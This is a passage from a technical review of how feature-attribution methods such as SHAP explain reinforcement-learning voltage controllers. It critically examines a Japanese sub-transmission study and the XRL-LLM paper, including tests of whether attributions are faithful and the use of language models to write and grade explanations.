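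The list should also give the load disconnected at each bus and how long each voltage took to recover. During the fault at bus 3, the agent left the load at bus 4 connected. An attribution of that choice could show whether the agent responded to a recovering voltage at bus 4 or to load it had already shed elsewhere.

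## Explaining voltage-regulation decisions

One study of voltage regulation gives enough numbers to follow a single decision from the measurements to the command. In *Multi-Timescale Voltage Control Method Using Limited Measurable Information*, Matsushima, Aoki and colleagues (2025) trained two agents to regulate voltage in a simulated Japanese grid and applied SHAP to both. They noted that Ke Zhang and co-workers, who studied emergency control, had not analysed how the Q-values compare.

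### A 77 kV grid with few sensors

The simulated sub-transmission grid connects the long-distance network to local distribution. A substation transformer steps 154 kV down to 77 kV and feeds three lines: A (58 km), C (33 km) and E (11 km). The team took this layout from a standard model of the Institute of Electrical Engineers of Japan and added three solar plants to line C. Together the plants can produce 220 MW, and the grid's total load is 286 MW.

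The transformer's tap changer has 17 positions and raises or lowers the voltage of all three lines together. The inverters at each solar plant can inject or absorb up to 20 megavars (Mvar) of reactive power. Injecting reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage.

Each node has a centre voltage, which engineers set in advance to allow for the usual effects of demand and solar output. It is 1.000 p.u. at the substation and 0.968 p.u. at node A8, near the far end of line A. The agents must keep every node within 0.03 p.u. (2.3 kV on this grid) of its centre voltage and between 0.909 and 1.045 p.u.

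Most of the nodes have no live voltage reading. The substation receives only 16 measurements: four voltages, the active and reactive power entering each line, and the active and reactive output of each solar plant. A neural network uses these to estimate the other 32 voltages. Matsushima and colleagues trained it on 51,840 power-flow calculations with different loads, solar output and reactive power, and its largest error on eight simulated test days was 0.0024 p.u. When they instead trained a separate network for each node, the largest error was 0.016 p.u., more than a quarter of the permitted range.

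The inverter agent sets the reactive power of all three plants every minute. It is an actor-critic controller trained with TD3, a refinement of DDPG. Its discount factor is zero, so it is trained to maximise only the reward for the present minute. The transformer agent is a Q-network that acts every five minutes, after the inverters have responded. It can move the tap up or down one position or leave it in place, and it loses 4 points of reward for each move, a penalty meant to limit wear. Both agents have 44 inputs, nearly three quarters of which are estimates. The inputs describe each node's distance from its centre voltage, the solar output, the tap position and the inverters' present reactive power.

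### Global scores over two days

Matsushima and colleagues computed SHAP scores for states from a test of 2,880 one-minute steps. The test combined the lightest and heaviest load days of the year with the most disruptive solar output in their records. For all three inverter commands, the most influential inputs were the solar output, the inverters' present reactive power and the tap position. Several line A voltages were also among the top 20 inputs, and low values of these voltages pushed the commands towards injecting reactive power. The team infers that the inverters on line C help support the voltage on line A.

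A low voltage at the end of line A reduced the transformer agent's Q-values for leaving the tap alone and for moving it down. It also raised the Q-value for moving the tap up, but less strongly.

These directions make physical sense, and they show that the agents respond to the state of the grid, which GridMind hardly did. But SHAP scores alone are not enough to support the inference about line A, because they measure how the inverter commands respond to line A's voltage, not how the commands change that voltage. Lines A and C meet only at the substation, so the commands' effect on line A is indirect and could be small.

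A simulation can measure it. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* does this for batteries on a 13-node network, by raising and lowering a battery's reactive power *Q* by a small amount δ and recording the voltage *V* at another node:

$$S = \frac{V(Q+\delta) - V(Q-\delta)}{2\delta}$$

During training, software uses this sensitivity to correct the agent's unsafe actions. The paper calls the resulting behaviour interpretable, but the sensitivity describes the grid, not the agent's reasons. For the Japanese grid, an engineer would need the same calculation alongside the attribution to see how much a megavar from line C raises the voltage on line A.

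The two test days also provide far fewer than 2,880 independent examples, because the transformer agent acts at only 576 of the 2,880 steps and consecutive states are much alike. Matsushima and colleagues saved the agents after each of 200 training episodes, tested every version on these same two days, and kept the 159th because it earned the highest reward. Of the 200 versions, 83 kept all voltages within 0.03 p.u. of their centres. Attributing the decisions of several of those 83 would show whether agents trained this way regularly rely on line A's voltages or only one version does.

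In the grid model, a higher tap position means a higher voltage, but the SHAP plots use the opposite scale. An engineer who missed the sentence explaining this would read the tap's influence backwards.

Plotting each input's scores against its values could show whether the agents learned the 0.03 p.u. limit itself. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) does this for compressed-air systems. The transformer agent's reward drops sharply when any node is more than 0.03 p.u. from its centre. If its scores for node A8 also change sharply at that limit, the agent has probably learned it. A straight line would suggest that the agent has learned only that lower voltage is worse.

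### The decision at step 1850

For comparison, the team trained benchmark agents that received neither the estimated voltages nor the power entering each line. At step 1850, almost seven hours into the heavy-load day, the voltage near the end of line A fell below its limit, and the benchmark agent did not change the tap. Node A8 stayed outside its limit for about 15 minutes.

Matsushima and colleagues then gave the grid state from that step to their proposed transformer agent, which chose to move the tap up.

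| Agent | Q(no change) | Q(tap down) | Q(tap up) | Choice | Margin over second best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 49.892 | 48.799 | 49.852 | No change | 0.040 |
| Proposed | 46.752 | 21.832 | 49.213 | Tap up | 2.461 |

They attributed each of the proposed agent's three Q-values separately. The low voltage on line A had negative scores for leaving the tap alone and for moving it down, and relatively positive scores for moving it up. The effect was most noticeable for moving the tap down, whose Q-value was only 21.832, 27 points below that of moving it up. Those scores explain the least about the agent's choice, because the close alternative was leaving the tap alone.

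A contrastive attribution would explain why the agent preferred "tap up" to "no change". Its scores would add up to 2.461 minus the average margin in the baseline states. If that average favored "no change" by a hypothetical 1 point, the scores would add up to 3.461. An engineer could see how much of the total came from node A5, how much came from the other line A voltages, and whether any input counted against tapping up. The team could have calculated this attribution from its existing scores, which it published only as charts.

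The transformer agent's Q-values also need careful interpretation because they cannot exceed 50. Its network calculates each one as an average over 51 fixed values between −100 and 50. By the published formula, a step with every voltage within limits earns about 13 to 17 points before penalties, so four such steps add up to more than 50. In ordinary operation, quite different actions may therefore have similar Q-values just below 50.

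That may have happened to the benchmark if it used the same range. The ceiling could have compressed a larger difference, including the 4-point penalty for moving the tap, into the margin of 0.040, which looks like a near tie. SHAP would divide the compressed values correctly among the inputs, but its output would not reveal the compression. Anyone applying feature attribution to such a network should first check how often its Q-values approach the ceiling.

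The near-equal Q-values also led the team to choose standard SHAP over DeepSHAP, whose approximation errors might matter when the margin is small. This concern is reasonable, but standard SHAP also has to approximate, because 44 inputs form about 1.8 × 10¹³ coalitions. The paper doesn't report the size of the resulting error.

### From 0.245 to 4.9 Mvar

The inverter agent's outputs are easier to interpret. Its actor produces a number between −1 and 1 for each solar plant, and software multiplies it by the plant's limit of 20 Mvar. For the plant at node C6 the output was 0.245, which gives 0.245 × 20 = 4.9 Mvar. The other commands at step 1850 convert in the same way:

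| Plant | Proposed agent's output | Proposed agent, Mvar | Benchmark's output | Benchmark, Mvar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | 0.245 | 4.9 | −0.016 | −0.3 |
| C7 | 0.095 | 1.9 | −0.090 | −1.8 |
| C10 | 0.059 | 1.2 | −0.056 | −1.1 |
| Total | | 8.0 | | −3.2 |

The attribution scores also convert to megavars, so a score of 0.05 for one voltage corresponds to 1 Mvar. If charts showed the scores in megavars, engineers would not have to convert them.

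Matsushima and colleagues say that the line A voltages raised the commands, and the scores support this. They also say that the agent stopped at 4.9 Mvar because a larger injection could have disturbed the voltage on line C. This is a plausible guess, which they could test by simulating a larger injection and checking the voltages on line C.

In operation, the transformer agent acts after the inverters and responds to the resulting grid state, but the team appears to have given both agents the same recorded state. If so, the attribution of the tap change may explain a decision in a situation that the transformer agent would not have faced. The proposed inverter agent would have supplied 11.2 Mvar more than the benchmark did. Node A5 was only 0.0006 p.u. beyond its limit, so the extra reactive power would have brought it back within the limit if each megavar raised the voltage there by about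 0.00005 p.u. Recalculating the power flow after the inverter commands would show whether A5 would still have been beyond its limit.

### Attributing estimated voltages

The chart for step 1850 shows node A5 at 0.347 on a scale from 0 (−0.1 p.u.) to 1 (+0.1 p.u.). This puts the node 0.0306 p.u. below its centre voltage, which is about 46 volts beyond the limit on a 77 kV line. The estimator's largest error in testing was 0.0024 p.u., or about 185 volts, which is four times the amount by which A5 exceeded the limit.

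The paper does not specify whether the 0.0306 is a simulated voltage or an estimate. If it is an estimate, the actual voltage could have been from 0.0282 to 0.0330 p.u. below the centre, so node A5 may have been within its limit. If it is the simulated voltage, the agent could have received a different number in operation, and the attribution could have been different too.

Errors in estimated voltages carry over into the attributions computed from them. The score for node A5 describes how the agent responded to the estimate it received, so the score can be correct even when the estimate is wrong. Matsushima and colleagues consider the estimates accurate enough that their errors do not affect control. Their simulation supports this for two days, but it does not show that the scores would also be unaffected.

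An analyst could find out by shifting the estimates by up to 0.0024 p.u. and recomputing the decision and the scores. In some runs, the analyst should shift the line A estimates together, because they depend on the same few measurements and probably share errors. On a real grid, the errors could be larger than 0.0024 p.u., since the team trained and tested the estimator on the same grid model.

Another approach is to treat the estimator and the agent as one function and attribute its output to the 16 measurements and the tap position. These 17 inputs form 131,072 coalitions, few enough to evaluate them all. The scores might show that the tap change depended mainly on the power entering line A. A technician can inspect the meter that measures this power but cannot inspect an estimated voltage in the same way. Scores for node voltages are still more useful to an operator who wants to know which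 part of the grid the agent responded to.

Combining the two networks also avoids some impossible inputs, such as a very low voltage at A5 and a high one at the next node, because the estimator calculates all 32 voltages from the same 16 measurements. Some impossible inputs remain because not every combination of the 16 measurements can occur.

Matsushima and colleagues propose using the global scores to find the nodes whose voltages most affect the agents' decisions, then checking the voltage estimates there and retraining the estimator if those estimates are poor. This makes sense for a utility with few sensors. The same ranking could help the utility decide where to install its next sensor.

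### Whether SHAP confirms that the control works

The evidence that the proposed method is effective comes from the simulation, in which its agents kept every node within its limits for two days, while node A8 went out of range twice under the benchmark. According to the paper's abstract, SHAP "confirms the effectiveness of the proposed method", but the attribution only describes the agents. An agent that responded to low voltage in the right direction but far too weakly could have SHAP scores with the same signs and still fail to keep the nodes within their limits.

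Matsushima and colleagues also conclude that SHAP helps explain the difference between the two methods. But they publish attributions only for the proposed agents and give only the outputs for the benchmark. The Q-values in the table already show that the two transformer agents disagreed. Attributing the benchmark's decision to its inputs might have shown which ones favoured leaving the tap alone.

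The comparison cannot isolate the value of the estimated voltages either, because the benchmark also lacked the six measurements of power entering the lines. The estimator's only live inputs are the 16 measurements, which it converts to voltages using what it learned about this grid from the power-flow calculations. An agent that received all 16 measurements directly might have learned the same in training and moved the tap at step 1850. Testing such an agent would show whether the estimator was necessary.

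The team argues that the proposed agents do better because they can use line A's voltages. The SHAP scores make this explanation more credible because they show that those voltages influenced the agents' decisions.

### Several inverters and several agents

In the Japanese study, one network controls all three inverters, so their coordination is fairly easy to examine. Because Shapley values are linear, an analyst can add the three sets of scores to explain the total injection of 8.0 Mvar, which affects line A more than any single command does. Subtracting the scores for C10 from those for C6 would explain why one plant supplied 3.7 Mvar more than the other.

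The three inverter commands had similar lists of important inputs, but the lists are not three independent confirmations. The commands come from the same network, and training encourages them to move together because the reward penalises one inverter injecting reactive power while another absorbs it.

The link between the inverter agent and the transformer agent is harder to explain because each receives the result of the other's last action as an input, and two separate charts do not show how one agent's action affected the other's. For example, the present reactive power at C6 may have a high score in a decision to leave the tap alone. To explain that reactive power, the analyst has to attribute the inverter agent's command from the same minute, which depended on the earlier tap position.

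Newer designs divide control among more agents. In *Attention-Enabled Hierarchical Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Coordinated Voltage Control* (Riaz, Sajjad and Akmal, 2026), a central layer switches capacitors every hour, and local agents adjust inverters and other fast devices every 15 minutes. In tests on 33-bus and 118-bus grids, the design had 84–99% fewer voltage violations and 12–44% lower power losses than other multi-agent controllers.

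Riaz and colleagues identify limited interpretability as a weakness of earlier multi-agent methods. Their agents use attention, a mechanism that gives more weight to information from the neighbouring areas that matter most at the moment. A large weight shows that an agent drew heavily on information from a neighbouring area, but not whether that information led it to inject more or less reactive power. An attribution of the agent's command would give the direction and size of that information's effect.

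With several agents, the term "Shapley value" can refer to two different calculations. One scores the measurements an agent uses, to explain that agent's command. The other divides a joint result, such as a reduction in voltage violations, among the agents. The definition in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers both the features of a prediction and the players in a game. *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which includes an application to energy networks, concerns the second calculation. Scores for agents could help a utility identify which inverters contribute most to voltage control, but they would not explain why one of them absorbed reactive power at noon.

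*XRL-LLM* uses a language model to turn attributions for a learned voltage controller on a 33-bus grid into text. *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy in Distribution Network Control* (Dobravec and Žabkar, 2025) summarises a voltage-control policy for a Slovenian low-voltage network with typical sequences of its behaviour. Outside grid control, *Interpreting multi-agent reinforcement learning decisions via key feature activation* (2026) modifies the agents' neural networks to make their decisions interpretable, and reports that the modified networks perform better than the originals. A utility would have to replace its controller to use this approach.

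No published study seems to have applied feature attribution to the joint decision of several separately trained voltage-control agents. If the agents control inverters, an analyst could attribute the total reactive power that the inverters supply. If each agent sees only local measurements, the analyst can pool all the measurements into one list, because the marginal version of SHAP gives an agent a score of zero for any measurement it doesn't receive. The analyst can then add the agents' scores for each measurement to get its contribution to the total, provided that every attribution uses the same baseline states.

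## Testing whether an attribution is faithful to the controller

An attribution is faithful if it matches what the controller computes. Scores can look sensible to an engineer and still be unfaithful, so the analyst has to test them against the controller. Checking that the scores add up to the output minus the baseline output is not enough, because KernelSHAP forces this sum even when its estimates are poor.

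Researchers often skip such tests. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed papers that explained reinforcement-learning agents with saliency maps, which are attributions drawn over an image. Of the 46 claims they found about what an agent was doing, only three came with further experimental evidence. *XRL-LLM* is unusual among grid studies in checking its attributions with a power-flow simulation, so it is a good case for examining what each test can show.

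### A voltage controller with written explanations

In *XRL-LLM*, Shrenik Jadhav, Birva Sevak and Van-Hai Bui explain a voltage controller for the IEEE 33-bus feeder, a standard model of a local network that branches out from one substation. The agent's 37 inputs are the voltages at all 33 buses, the on/off states of two capacitor banks and the positions of two tap changers. It chooses from nine actions, which are to do nothing, switch either capacitor bank on or off, or move either tap changer one step up or down. The team trained the agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how far each update can change the policy. The actor is small, with about 7,000 weights.

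KernelSHAP scores the 37 inputs for each decision, using 80 sampled coalitions and 15 baseline points. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini then writes an explanation of about 60 words from the three inputs with the largest absolute scores, the voltages, the chosen action and a description of the feeder.

The preprint of March 2026, which gives these details, had not been peer reviewed. A reviewed version has since appeared in the journal *Energies*, and its abstract repeats the main figures. The control results come from 50 simulated episodes:

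| | Light load | Normal load | Heavy load | Critical load | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 7 | 26 | 8 | 9 | 50 |
| Buses outside limits before control | 1.6 | 7.8 | 15.4 | 22.6 | 10.7 |
| Buses outside limits after control | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| Average reduction | 71.4% | 96.8% | 92.7% | 86.1% | 90.5% |

The agent removed every violation in 58% of the episodes. The low percentage under light load is probably an artefact. It equals five sevenths, which would be the average if two of the seven episodes started with no violations and were counted as zero improvement.

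The published reward does not fit the published training results. With the signs as printed, it is

$$r = -\alpha \sum_i |V_i - 1| \;-\; \beta N \;-\; \gamma c$$

where *N* is the number of buses outside their limits and *c* is 1 if the action switches a device. Every term is zero or negative, so no episode can earn more than zero. Yet the team reports that the mean reward rose from about −204 to +17.3. The agent probably trained on a different reward, perhaps one that gave points for removing violations. The training chart also covers only about 4,800 of the 50,000 steps and continues as a projection. The devices vary too: the list of actions has tap changers at buses 6 and 28, but an example scenario uses one at bus 0.

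KernelSHAP explains the trained network regardless of the reward used to train it, so none of this makes the attributions wrong. But another team could not rebuild the same agent from the paper to check the attributions.

### Repeating the calculation

KernelSHAP samples subsets of the inputs at random, so a second run on the same decision gives slightly different scores. If the top three inputs change from run to run, the explanation partly reflects the random sampling.

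This is a real risk in *XRL-LLM*, which estimates scores for 37 inputs from a sample of 80 coalitions out of about 1.4 × 10¹¹. The standard SHAP package would sample 2,122 by default. With 15 baseline points for each coalition, that would take about 32,000 evaluations of a very small network, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a second. The paper reports that LIME was less stable than SHAP across repeated runs but gives no figures for either.

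In an invented example, the voltage at bus 17 scores 0.20 on average over 20 runs and the voltage at bus 16 scores 0.17, each with a standard deviation of 0.03. The difference between them in a single run averages 0.03 with a standard deviation of √(0.03² + 0.03²) = 0.042, so bus 16 scores higher in about one run in four. Averaging the 20 runs cuts this standard deviation to 0.009, which is enough to settle the order. If the order remains unsettled after averaging, the analyst should report a tie.

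The analyst should also repeat the calculation with another baseline. *XRL-LLM* uses 15 points that summarise 50 states recorded while a random policy operated the devices. An engineer might prefer to compare with a healthy feeder or with states the trained agent encounters. The scores should differ, because they are measured relative to the baseline. But if bus 17 ranks first only against the random policy's states, the explanation has to include that.

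Repeated runs cannot reveal an error that occurs in all of them, such as explaining the wrong output. *XRL-LLM* is unclear about which output it explains. It describes the scores as contributions to the action's probability but defines the output as a logit, the number that goes into softmax. An input can score highly for a logit without affecting which action the agent chooses, as with the microgrid agent's raw weights.

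### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, tests an attribution method by replacing the network's trained weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and computing the attribution again. If the scores hardly change, they cannot depend on what the network learned. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), some popular methods for images failed this test. The same review describes a companion test that retrains the network on shuffled labels. A controller has no labels, so the nearest equivalent would be to shuffle the rewards during training.

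Spearman's rank correlation can compare the two sets of scores:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *d* is the difference between an input's two ranks and *n* is the number of inputs. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical. With 37 inputs, two unrelated rankings will usually have a correlation between −0.33 and 0.33.

KernelSHAP may fail a test that randomizes the network's weights, even though it works entirely from the network's outputs, because an input's score also depends on how far the input is from its baseline. If the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, the score is the weight times that distance. The voltages that have sagged most may therefore rank highest even when the weights are random, in which case an operator could get much the same ranking by sorting the voltages. The analyst should also compute that sorted list and check how much the attribution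 adds to it.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) warns that a method can fail a randomisation test for reasons other than ignoring the weights, and notes that the original tests ignored the scores' signs. A failure is a reason to investigate, not proof of a bad method. Passing is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because software that accidentally swapped the scores of buses 16 and 17 would easily pass. *XRL-LLM* does not report a randomisation test.

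### Altering high-scored and low-scored inputs

A more direct test is to change the inputs that the attribution ranks highest and see whether the controller responds. Changing the inputs it marks as unimportant should make little difference. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes these two tests together as the usual way to measure faithfulness. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for explanations of reinforcement-learning agents, also uses measures based on perturbing an agent's inputs.

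The result for high-scored inputs means little without the result for low-scored ones. Suppose that changing the top input changes the action in 80% of cases. If changing a randomly chosen input does so in 10% of cases, the top input influences the action much more than a typical input does, as its score implies. If the figure for a random input is 75%, the agent is close to a different decision, and almost any disturbance will change its action.

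The analyst should replace each input with its value in the baseline that the attribution used, and record any change in the agent's preference as well as in its action. Replacing a voltage can reduce the chosen action's lead over the next-best action from 40 points to 2 without changing the choice.

A faithful attribution can fail a test that changes one input at a time if some inputs are redundant. For example, if the voltages at buses 16 and 17 carry nearly the same information, the agent may respond only when both change. Changing neighbouring buses together avoids this problem.

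The survey measures the fall in the agent's performance, which for a voltage controller would mean counting violations in a simulation. This measure can miss a change in the agent's behaviour. If a false voltage reading at one bus makes the agent switch a different capacitor, the agent may perform just as well, even though that reading determined its action.

KernelSHAP has an advantage in this test because it calculates its scores from the same kind of replacement. Like KernelSHAP, the test can give the controller physically impossible states.

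### Comparing methods

Another check is to explain the same decision with a second method. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), a study of 25 practitioners, participants considered two methods to disagree when they chose different top features or gave a top feature opposite signs. Eighteen also paid close attention to the order of the features. Participants seldom compared the attribution values.

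Opposite signs are the most serious of these for a grid controller, because one explanation then says that a low voltage favoured raising the tap and the other says that it counted against it. But both can be correct. The two invented controllers below respond to a single voltage, and the numbers show how strongly each prefers raising the tap to doing nothing:

| Voltage (p.u.) | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
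|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 0 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Controller B | 0 | 12 | 10 | 8 |

The voltage is now 0.90 p.u. and the baseline is 1.00 p.u., so SHAP gives voltage a score of +10 in both controllers. The gradient describes only small changes around 0.90. If the voltage falls a little further, A's preference for raising the tap grows, while B's shrinks. So for B, SHAP indicates that low voltage favoured raising the tap, and the gradient indicates the opposite. The analyst can resolve the disagreement by evaluating the controller's network at voltages between 0.88 and 1.00, which in this case would also reveal a possible flaw in B.

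Agreement between attribution methods is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems, because the methods can share an error. DeepSHAP and ordinary SHAP may have shared one in Li and colleagues' study of overloaded lines.

### Re-solving the power flow

*XRL-LLM* avoids impossible states by changing loads in the grid model instead of editing voltage readings directly. To test the voltage at a bus, it changes the load there so that the voltage moves towards 1.0 p.u., solves the power flow again, and gives the agent all 33 new voltages. It counts the attribution as faithful if the agent then chooses a different action.

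| Load | Top three inputs, average | Top input alone | Consistency of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.52 | Chart only | 0.86 |
| Normal | Chart only | Chart only | 0.86 |
| Heavy | Chart only | 0.89 | Chart only |
| Critical | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| All | 0.66 | Not stated | Not stated |

The first column rises at each load level, and the overall figure implies an average of about 0.65 for normal and heavy load. The last column compares how the inputs rank by score with how they rank by observed influence.

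The paper defines the first column both as the share of scenarios in which changing any of the three inputs changes the action and as an average over the three. It must be the average, because changing any of the three would change the action at least as often as changing the top one alone, yet under critical load the first column is 0.81 and the figure for the top input alone is 0.86.

The test also seems to have been very small. The values 0.86, 0.81 and 0.71 are 6/7, 17/21 and 5/7 rounded to two decimals, so there were probably seven critical scenarios. With six successes out of seven, the true rate for the top input could plausibly lie between about 50% and 97%. If there were also seven light scenarios, the rise from light to critical load would amount to six more changed actions out of 21.

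A more basic problem is that changing the load at one bus moves voltages throughout the feeder. For a branching feeder, the change is approximately

$$\Delta V_i \approx -\left(R_{ij}\,\Delta P_j + X_{ij}\,\Delta Q_j\right)$$

where Δ*P* and Δ*Q* are the changes in active and reactive load at bus *j*, and *R* and *X* are the resistance and reactance of the line that buses *i* and *j* share on their way from the substation, all in per unit. Neighbouring buses share nearly all of it. Raising the voltage at bus 17 by 0.05 p.u. might raise it by 0.045 at the next bus and by smaller amounts all the way back to the substation. If the agent then changes its action, any of those voltages could be the reason.

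Overwriting a single voltage changes the input without changing the underlying situation, which Atrey and colleagues call a distortion. Re-solving the power flow avoids this weakness but is what they call a "fat-hand" intervention, one that unintentionally alters other relevant parts of the system.

A base rate for low-scored inputs would show how much this matters, but *XRL-LLM* does not give one. Judging by its results, the rate could be high. If the top input changed the action in 6 of 7 critical scenarios, and the top three did so in 17 of 21 trials overall, counting each input separately, then the second and third inputs succeeded in 11 of 14, or 79%. That is close to the 86% for the top input, and a bus near the bottom of the list might do nearly as well.

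The team concludes that attributions are most faithful under critical load, because the agent's decisions then depend mainly on a few buses. A simpler explanation is that the test changes the grid more under critical load. Under light load, most voltages are already near 1.0 p.u., so moving one to 1.0 has little effect. Under critical load, about 23 of the 33 buses are below their limit, so the same test moves a voltage much further and may clear several violations at once. The agent would then be more likely to change its action whichever bus the attribution had chosen. The analyst could separate the two explanations by moving voltages by the same amount at every load level.

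The test also allows a comparison of attribution methods:

| Method | Faithfulness, all loads | Faithfulness, critical load | Score of the resulting text |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.65 | 0.74 | 4.08 |
| LIME | 0.53 | 0.67 | 3.96 |
| Gradient | 0.46 | 0.50 | 3.72 |

KernelSHAP's faithfulness under critical load is 0.74 here and 0.81 in the main test, and the paper does not explain the difference. The difference is as large as the gap between KernelSHAP and LIME, so there is only weak evidence that KernelSHAP is better than LIME under critical load. In *XRL-Bench*, gradient-based methods such as DeepSHAP were more faithful than methods that perturb the inputs. This is a reason not to choose a method based on one benchmark, though it does not contradict *XRL-LLM*, which tested only a plain gradient.

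A small addition would make the power-flow test much more informative. After re-solving, the analyst can give the agent two mixed states as well, one with only the tested voltage updated and one with only the others updated. The actions below are invented:

| Voltage at bus 17 | All other voltages | Agent's action |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Switch capacitor on |
| New | Original | Switch capacitor on |
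| Original | New | Do nothing |
| New | New | Do nothing |

*XRL-LLM* compares only the states in the first and last rows, so it would count the attribution to bus 17 as faithful. The middle rows show that the other voltages caused the change. The mixed states are physically impossible, but the analyst uses them here only to work out how much each input contributed to a change already seen between two possible states.

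Changing a load does not alter capacitor states or tap positions, so these need a different procedure. The analyst can set the device in the grid model, re-solve it, and use the same four states.

### What the scores cannot reveal

Some limits remain even if the software calculates the Shapley values perfectly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied what a user can infer from a score about how a model responds to small changes in an input. Their theorem covers methods whose scores add up to the output minus its baseline and which treat sums of separate functions consistently. SHAP has both properties. For any rule that draws its conclusion from the score alone,

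$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the probability of not reporting it when the model lacks it. Both are worst cases over all the models the user considers possible. A coin toss already achieves equality, so the score is no better than guessing.

Controllers A and B both get a score of +10, but a slightly lower voltage makes A more likely to raise the tap and B less likely to. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any class of models as flexible as neural networks contains such a pair for any score and any two behaviours near the present input.

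A worst case may not be typical, so they also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether attributions could show if increasing an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every experiment, while gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets. The SHAP calculations for those datasets used 500 coalitions and 100 baseline samples, far more than in *XRL-LLM*, so poor sampling is unlikely to explain SHAP's results.

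None of these networks was a controller, and a well-trained voltage agent may respond more regularly than the theorem assumes. Despite the result, the scores still divide the difference between the present and baseline outputs among the inputs. But an operator who reads "+10 for bus 17" will probably conclude that the agent would act more strongly if the voltage there fell further, and the score does not support that conclusion.

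Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the network directly. Suppose the output changes by at most *L* per unit of input, and the analyst evaluates it at *n* random values within a distance δ of the present one. The chance of detecting an effect of size ε is then at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

If *L*δ is 10 points and the smallest effect of interest is 0.25 points, 45 evaluations give a 90% chance of finding it. Grid controllers are small enough to test more thoroughly. Testing all 33 voltages in *XRL-LLM* one at a time, from 0.85 to 1.05 p.u. in steps of 0.001, would take 6,633 evaluations, fewer than one careful KernelSHAP run. This becomes impractical when many inputs vary together, because the number of combinations grows exponentially.

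*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of their overall importance can at once be faithful to each trained model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, meaning free of ties. The proof assumes that equally good models can rank the correlated inputs in opposite orders. The preprint reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Much of its analysis concerns decision trees.

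This means that bus 16 could rank above bus 17 in one version of a voltage controller and below it in the next, with both rankings correct for their own networks. The Zhangjiagang team retrained its agent twice a week, so its engineers could have seen such reversals without any change in the grid. *XRL-LLM* lists a single random seed, so readers cannot tell how much its rankings depend on the training run.

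Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging the attribution scores of at least 25 models and reporting interchangeable inputs as ties. That would show which inputs agents trained this way tend to rely on, but a utility runs one trained controller, and the average may not describe it.

Finally, a developer who wants to hide how a controller works can deliberately design it to produce harmless-looking attributions.

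### Explanations written and judged by a language model

*XRL-LLM* compares its written explanations with a raw list of the top three scores and with sentences produced by filling in a template. GPT-4o-mini graded all three formats from 1 to 5 in 30 scenarios.

| Quality | Raw SHAP | Template | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2.82 | 3.32 | 4.12 |
| Actionability | 1.64 | 2.35 | 4.29 |
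| Completeness | 2.24 | 2.83 | 4.17 |
| Conciseness | 3.15 | 3.86 | 3.96 |
| Overall | 2.46 | 3.09 | 4.13 |

According to the methods section, the same model wrote and graded the text, though a later section names GPT-4 as the default writer. A model may give higher grades to text in its own style and is likely to miss errors that it would make itself. The judge was not told which method produced each text, but a list of numbers is easy to tell from a paragraph. No operators took part. The team cites earlier work in which this kind of grading had a rank correlation of 0.514 with human judgments of summaries, which is only moderate agreement on an easier task.

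The grades also do not measure faithfulness. Accuracy here means that the text describes the grid, the action and the physics correctly. An explanation that attributes an action to low voltage at bus 17 could get full marks even if the agent ignored bus 17. The comparison of attribution methods supports this, since text based on gradients scored 3.72, well above the template, even though the inputs ranked highest by gradient changed the action less than half the time.

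Much of the language model's advantage seems to come from the description of the feeder in its prompt. In 15 critical-load scenarios, its text scored 4.23 with that description and 2.80 without it. The description contains engineering knowledge about the network and its devices, but nothing about the agent's reasons. Giving the language model scrambled attribution scores would be a useful control. If its text still scored about 4, the attribution would have little effect on the grade.

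The description may contain an error. The paper calls bus 24 electrically "downstream" of bus 17 and presents an explanation in which the capacitor bank at bus 24 provides local support for low voltage at bus 17. In the usual layout of this feeder, numbered from 0 as in the paper, bus 17 appears to be the last bus on the main line, and bus 24 the end of a short branch that leaves the main line at bus 2. If so, nothing is downstream of bus 17, and the two buses share only the first stretch of line from the substation. By the formula for Δ*V*, the capacitor would then raise the voltage at bus 17 only slightly. The team may have used a modified feeder, but the paper does not mention one.

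The language model turns the list of scores into a causal story, adding claims about where a capacitor can help that the raw scores don't contain. One wrong fact in the prompt can make that story convincing but false. An operator who believed it might wait for the voltage at bus 17 to recover instead of using a device that could raise it. The judge's grades offer little protection against such errors. Text written with the full description received the highest accuracy grade in that experiment, 4.33, and the paper presents this explanation as an example of what the full description makes possible.

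The team also generated five explanations per scenario to test consistency. At the recommended setting, the explanations' grades varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.08, but two explanations can get the same grade while giving different reasons. An operator would care more about whether the explanations name the same buses and the same effect.

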